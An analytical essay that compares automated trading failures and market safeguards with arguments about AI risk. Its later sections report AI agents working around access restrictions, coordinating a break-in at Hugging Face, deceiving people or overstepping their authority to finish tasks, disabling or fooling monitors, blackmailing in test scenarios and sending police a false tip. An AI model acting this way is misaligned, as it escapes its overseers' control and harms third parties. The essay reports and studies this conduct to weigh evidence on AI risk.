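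Min and Borch suggest stronger duties for market makers to keep trading in bad conditions. At the London Stock Exchange, derivatives market makers have to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME's Amsterdam exchange excuses market makers from a similar duty when volatility is extreme, which is when other traders need them most. But a market maker forced to keep trading on faulty data could suffer losses like Knight's, and Min and Borch accept that firms must still be able to use their kill switches.

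Coordinated halts avoid part of this problem. When an exchange pauses trading in a share, buyers and sellers stop together and return together through an auction, so nobody has to trade after others have withdrawn. This worked less well in August 2015 because exchanges paused funds and the shares they held at different times.

### Markets with different limits

The price bands for American shares do not cover government bonds. In October 2014, the price of US Treasury notes rose sharply for six minutes and fell back over the next six, for no apparent reason. The market recovered without a trading pause like those used for shares, which shows that some disturbances end without intervention.

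Cryptocurrency markets are a harsher test because many of their exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money, and no circuit breaker covers them all. If a trader puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy bitcoin, a 10% fall in the price would wipe out the trader's stake, so the exchange's software sells the bitcoin before the price falls that far. These forced sales lower the price further, which can trigger more forced sales.

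In October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, crypto exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions in roughly a day, according to news reports. The sales were an automatic safety measure to protect lenders and the exchanges. They resemble the automatic selling that made Wang and Saxena's simulated crash much worse.

Online sellers are subject to the least external control. No regulation like SEC Rule 15c3-5 required the two Amazon booksellers to set a maximum price, though the lack of a limit hardly matters if the book doesn't sell.

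### AI agents and the existing rules

These controls also cover the Robinhood accounts that AI agents trade, because the market access rule applies to orders that a broker handles for customers, whether a person or a program chose them. But the rule's limits mostly apply to one customer or one broker at a time. If 400 agents each sell $30,000 of shares that their owners already hold, no single order looks unusual and nobody exceeds a credit limit. Only price bands and market-wide halts respond to the combined effect, and only after the price has moved.

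Officials have noticed the risk, but their warnings and questions set no new limits. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could cause a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on a committee of the US House of Representatives sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions, including some about "herding behavior" among agents. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) linked lawmakers' concerns to Robinhood's new tools.

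ESMA's 2026 briefing is more specific but not binding. It treats trading as algorithmic whenever a program determines any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size, even if a trader must approve the order first. Human approval therefore does not excuse a firm from having automatic controls. The Citigroup case supports this position, since a trader there approved the mistaken order.

The briefing also recommends that firms consider retesting a program after retraining its machine-learning parts. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. Retesting addresses a weakness of limits set in advance, which may no longer suit a program after it has been retrained.

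It is unclear how many of the new agents have suitable controls. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that could halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven came with code, and none of the seven enforced a loss limit or position limit outside the model. But none of that code could send real orders, so it is weak evidence about commercial products. A survey they cite found that 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. That figure covers two safeguards and is not specific to trading.

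### What before-and-after comparisons leave open

Even if American shares never have another flash crash like the one in 2010, it will be hard to tell which control prevented one. Within a few years, regulators banned stub quotes, introduced price bands, lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts and set new standards for exchanges' computer systems, while trading firms changed their programs.

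Severe falls are also rare. Market-wide halts occurred on only one day from 1988 to 2019, so a decade without a severe fall is weak evidence about whether the rules work. Halts begin at unusually bad moments, so prices would probably recover somewhat without them. In March 2020, central banks and governments were also announcing emergency support, which moved prices on several of the days researchers compare.

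Differences between exchanges can provide better evidence. In March 2020, two exchanges limited how far a fund's price could move in the auction after a halt and extended the auction if the price had to move further, but Nasdaq did not yet do this. Funds that reopened without these limits were more likely to need another pause within half an hour, according to the MWCB Working Group. The exchanges list different funds, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but the funds went through the same crash on the same days. Pre-trade limits are harder to judge because firms rarely publish cases in which a limit blocked a ruinous order.

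## How the cases compare with what AI risk arguments predict

Trading firms, exchanges and regulators fixed most of the faults behind these failures, often after heavy losses. People draw different lessons about AI from this. Some expect AI to fail in similarly ordinary ways and engineers to fix it. Others see the market failures as small previews of what more capable systems could do. Still others see them as accidents of fast, tightly connected systems and think they reveal little about whether optimizers seek out loopholes.

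### Ordinary failures that people repaired

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the engineering view at length in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They mention the flash crash briefly but say little else about trading, so applying their argument to Knight Capital or HanMag goes beyond what they wrote.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that the companies that build and use AI will prevent most accidents, because careless companies lose business, and it calls for regulation to cover the gaps. Its example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise, which lost its license. Trading firms suffered similar market consequences. A competitor bought Knight soon after its loss, and HanMag went bankrupt.

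Narayanan and Kapoor also think the main defenses should be outside the AI system. Email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a price band blocks an absurd trade even if no one knows why a program attempted it. Finally, they argue that a system must prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a robot that steals paperclips because its owner asked for them "as quickly as possible" would never be given important tasks.

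The trading cases give good reason to doubt this last argument. The fault in Knight's router did no harm for seven years. People close to the 2010 sell order said its algorithm had handled much larger orders without similar trouble. Success under ordinary conditions was poor evidence of what would happen once the code or the market changed. The essay itself describes a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

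Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that testing is only one layer of protection. They want society to be resilient, meaning able to absorb failures and recover, and the markets did recover from every failure described here. But they list exceptions to their optimism, including a company so large that its failure harms everyone and an AI system that escapes and copies itself. The trading cases support their view of failures that a firm or a market can absorb, but can't test the exceptions, which are mostly what worries people about AI.

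### Small previews of a larger problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the flash crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book about machines that surpass human intelligence. He is more cautious than people who cite the crash as a warning about AI. He calls his account a digression because the programs were not very intelligent and the threat they posed was "fundamentally different" from the one that concerns him.

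Bostrom still drew lessons from the crash. Simple programs can interact in complicated ways that nobody expects. Competent people can also give a program an instruction based on a sensible assumption, such as that high trading volume means high liquidity, and the program will keep following the instruction after the assumption fails. His last lesson is more favorable to automation. The exchange's pause helped end the crash, and it was automatic because its designers correctly expected events too fast for people to respond to. Bostrom thought safety measures for superintelligent machines would also need to be in place beforehand.

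*Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) instead credits human intervention with recovering the day's losses. People did cancel the most extreme trades that evening, but the E-mini began to recover within seconds of the automatic pause, so Bostrom's account fits the evidence better.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that errors tolerable in one AI agent could compound when many agents respond to one another, and cites research on the flash crash in support. It also cites Calvano's pricing experiment as evidence that a group of agents may do harm that no single agent would. Developers mostly test systems one at a time, so they could miss both problems. The paper describes the risks from groups of advanced agents as distinct from those of less advanced technology, so its argument is not simply an extrapolation from older software.

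Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, made a more specific prediction in 2023. According to Frazier, he expected a future financial crisis to come from many institutions relying on the same model or data source. The economist Tyler Cowen replied that wider use of AI would bring more models and more varied strategies. Wang and Saxena's simulation partly supports both views. Varied investing styles made crashes rarer, but enough similar agents still caused one.

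Bostrom's remark is the best objection to treating the crash as a preview. If advanced AI is dangerous because it finds harmful strategies that its designers did not foresee, a crash caused mainly by simple rules is not an example of that danger. The best reply is that the crash previews the position people will be in, whatever the machines are like. People let a system act automatically on an assumption, and they learn where the assumption fails only when the damage starts. As a commentator quoted in OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat Yet* (2015) put it, a machine "doesn't have to be superintelligent to do a lot of damage". This reply is sound, but it defends a weaker claim than the one Bostrom's book is about.

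### Accidents of fast, connected systems

Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Min and Borch argue that automated markets as a whole meet the theory's two conditions, which are unforeseen interactions and too little time to intervene. They compare trading programs to the missile warning systems Perrow studied, in which each side's equipment watches and reacts to the other's.

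Neither condition involves goals or search. A network of fixed rules can meet both conditions, while a powerful optimizer may not meet either if it works alone on a slow problem. Min and Borch were writing about markets, so the implication for AI risk is an inference from their work. If they are right about the causes, the famous crashes are weak evidence for or against loophole-seeking.

A critic can object that normal accident theory explains too much, because almost any failure of complicated technology looks like a normal accident afterwards. Air travel is also fast and complicated, yet Baxter and Cartlidge contrast its very good safety record with the "chequered" record of high-frequency trading. The Citigroup error began with a number entered in the wrong box. Perrow himself denied that the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident and blamed it on wrongdoing.

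Min and Borch can answer that the theory is about why small errors spread, whatever started them, and that good organization explains part of aviation's success. That answer seems right for Knight and the flash crash. It fits the airline pricing spiral less well, because the spiral developed over hundreds of flights and people had plenty of time to intervene.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the five questions to the main cases and experiments.

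| Case | Did it search? | Did the harm score well? | Did it get round a fix? | Did it resist being stopped? | What stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | No | No | No | No | Staff, after 45 minutes |
| Everbright, 2013 | No | No | No | No | Staff, minutes after a two-second burst |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Perhaps, in timing sales | Yes, on a mistaken instruction | No | No | Mostly automatic limits, then the trader |
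| Flash crash, 2010 | Mostly no | Yes, for the sell program | No | No | An automatic pause in futures |
| Amazon book, 2011 | No | No known objective | No | No | A price reset, only briefly |
| Airline seats | Yes | Yes, on a false forecast | No | No | Analysts, over years |
| Meta ads, 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | No evidence | No | Staff, within hours |
| HanMag, 2013 | Yes, but a limit probably failed | Unclear | No | No | An employee, within three minutes |
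| Zillow, 2021 | People allegedly raised its offers | It met a buying target but hurt profit | No | No | Executives, over months |
| Q-learning sellers | Yes | Yes | No, with few options | No means to | The end of the experiment |
| Language models as sellers | Unclear | Often | Unclear | None reported | The end of the experiment |
| Simulated language-model traders | No | No | No | No | An automatic halt, when switched on |

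Only two rows, airline seats and Q-learning sellers, clearly involve a system that searched and found that the harmful action scored well. Neither case looked like an accident, because the airline's planes were fuller than before and the sellers' profits rose. The fast, alarming failures came mostly from fixed rules and faults. Two cases, one of them an experiment, are too few to establish a pattern. But they suggest that the most spectacular losses are a poor place to start looking for the harm that AI risk arguments describe, because an optimizer's owner has little reason for alarm while it is succeeding on its own measure.

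The columns on getting round a fix and resisting a stop contain no clear "yes". Both sides would have expected this of most of these programs because they had few options, so even a dozen such results should not change either side's view.

A system with more options would provide a better test. Suppose people who accept the AI risk arguments think such a system has a 50% chance of getting round a particular restriction, and skeptics think the chance is 10%. The odds that the AI risk view is right would rise fivefold if the system got round the restriction, and fall by nearly half (to 0.5/0.9 of their previous value) if it didn't. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why one well-documented case involving a capable system could matter more than all the trading accidents.

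The final column gives more support to the skeptic. A suitable automatic limit, where one existed, usually reduced the harm without anyone having to understand the fault. In cases without one, people generally acted after most of the damage had occurred.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about these cases often run together four claims, and evidence for one can easily pass as evidence for the others.

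The Everbright, HanMag and Knight cases establish beyond reasonable doubt that automated systems can cause harm before a human reviews their actions, and few people on either side would dispute this. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on human approval of every action. They expect that under such a rule, reviewers would approve actions without properly checking them, or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. The Citigroup trader who overrode 711 warnings without reading them all is a good example of the first outcome.

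A proxy can fail outside its usual range. Trading volume stopped tracking liquidity in 2010, and past full-fare sales stopped tracking what airline passengers would pay. Frazier gives another example from 2024, when the ride-hailing company Lyft published an earnings report in which a typing error made an expected gain in profitability ten times too large. Trading algorithms quickly bought the shares, which rose 60% in after-hours trading before people noticed the error. Published accounts are usually a good guide to a company's prospects, so trading on them was reasonable on most days. The claim that proxies can fail in this way is also well supported, and it is the one that Bostrom's discussion of the flash crash illustrates.

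The market evidence is much thinner for the claim that a system can search out loopholes. The Q-learning sellers apparently discovered retaliation, and a language model in Vending-Bench organized a price-fixing agreement that nobody had suggested. The optimizer's curse shows that a program can favor its own errors without looking for them, which makes wide searches risky but involves no skill at evading rules. Knight, Everbright and the Amazon book have no bearing on this claim.

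No market case supports the prediction that a system can resist correction. Staff struggled to stop several programs, but none of those programs acted to protect itself.

Each claim could be true without the next. A firm can choose a bad proxy without having an optimizer that exploits it, and a system can find loopholes without resisting shutdown. But the problems the claims describe make each other worse. If harm can happen faster than people can review it, a system that searches for loopholes has more time to exploit one before anyone closes it.

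### Who found the way round?

People did adapt to restrictions in these cases. In 2018, Citigroup's staff split an order that an exchange had rejected as too large. This closely resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, except that employees found the workaround. Zillow's managers allegedly raised the prices their models recommended in order to meet a target. According to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, regulators seemed to think Navinder Sarao had kept placing misleading orders for much of the five years after the flash crash. He chose this tactic himself and used a program to move the orders.

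A skeptic can fairly say that people, not software, looked for gaps in the rules at trading firms in 2012. That is less reassuring when companies give AI agents the jobs of the people who found the gaps. An agent that can read a rejection message, consider why the order failed and write a new one has the same opportunity to find a gap as Citigroup's staff had.

Two reports suggest that some agents take such opportunities. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, worked around restrictions on what it could reach, with minimal real-world impact. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI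 models.

These reports are better evidence for loophole-seeking than the market cases, because the systems had many possible actions and took ones their developers did not want. They do not quite match the third of the five questions, because nobody had blocked a particular tactic and then watched for the closest substitute. They therefore do not show how often repeated fixes would fail. Like the famous trading losses, they are also a selected sample, so they mostly show that such behavior occurs.

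These cases are weaker evidence that AI systems resist correction. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which predates the Hugging Face break-in, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. In a September assessment of its own models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that the models kept to the exercises it had set and in some cases tried to stop the task. A company has reason to describe its own incidents as narrow, but METR's finding about long-term power is consistent with Anthropic's account.

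The evidence that AI models resist human control comes mainly from invented scenarios. Anthropic found that models from leading developers took harmful actions, including blackmail, in some of these scenarios. It has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behavior in its original blackmail tests. Such experiments show that a model can act against the people in charge of it under some conditions, but not how often those conditions arise in ordinary use.

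### Do market remedies carry over?

Exchanges can cancel a trade because they keep the record of who owns what, and both parties have agreed to their rules. Few other activities have such a record. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model, carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Police can discard a tip, but they can't recover the time investigators spent on it or undo any distress to a victim's family. Nobody can cancel the release of stolen data. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing systems whose actions can be reversed, which is good advice where reversal is possible.

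Pausing carries over better to other activities, but only to those that can safely stop. Investors lose little if they can't trade for five minutes, whereas pausing the control of a power grid or an aircraft could itself cause a disaster. Even in markets, someone has to coordinate the pause. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) concluded that official pauses can help but that "unco-ordinated breaks can do more harm than good".

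Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This resembles an exchange halting trading, but it covers only one company's tests, and no equivalent of an exchange controls every AI agent's access to the internet.

Loss limits work only if harm can be measured in money while it is still small. This is possible for a trading firm, whose losses accumulate over thousands of orders. A control that trips after three faulty actions prevents 99.7% of the harm from a thousand equally harmful ones, but none of the harm from a single irreversible act. A loss limit also fails if the loss falls on someone else. It would never stop the Q-learning sellers, because the firm was making money at its customers' expense. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a related difficulty. They note that regulators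 have done much less about social media than about transport, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm.

A speed limit may be the easiest remedy to apply to other systems, since it works without a price or knowledge of what went wrong. Frazier describes a proposal by Albert Kyle, one of the researchers who studied the flash crash records, for exchanges where each order includes a maximum trading rate. If Everbright's daily quota of 80 million yuan had been released evenly over Shanghai's four-hour trading day, its program could have bought about 0.7 million yuan of shares in the two minutes before staff noticed, instead of 7.27 billion. Limiting an AI agent to a few messages an hour would also give people time to react, although one message may be enough to do harm.

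All these controls worked on programs that were not trying to evade them. Citigroup's staff got around a limit on order size with one simple change, and a capable agent might do the same. A limit on the total of all orders is harder to evade than a limit on each one. Controls also work best when the system they restrain can't alter them, as with an exchange's circuit breaker, which trading programs can't access. AI companies' controls are less secure. METR found that real monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and that agents could disable or fool them.

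Repair also depends on finding out what went wrong. After the flash crash, two regulators with legal powers worked on their account for almost five months, and researchers could examine a record of every E-mini trade. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says that a small outside team investigating that break-in was at OpenAI for six days. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.
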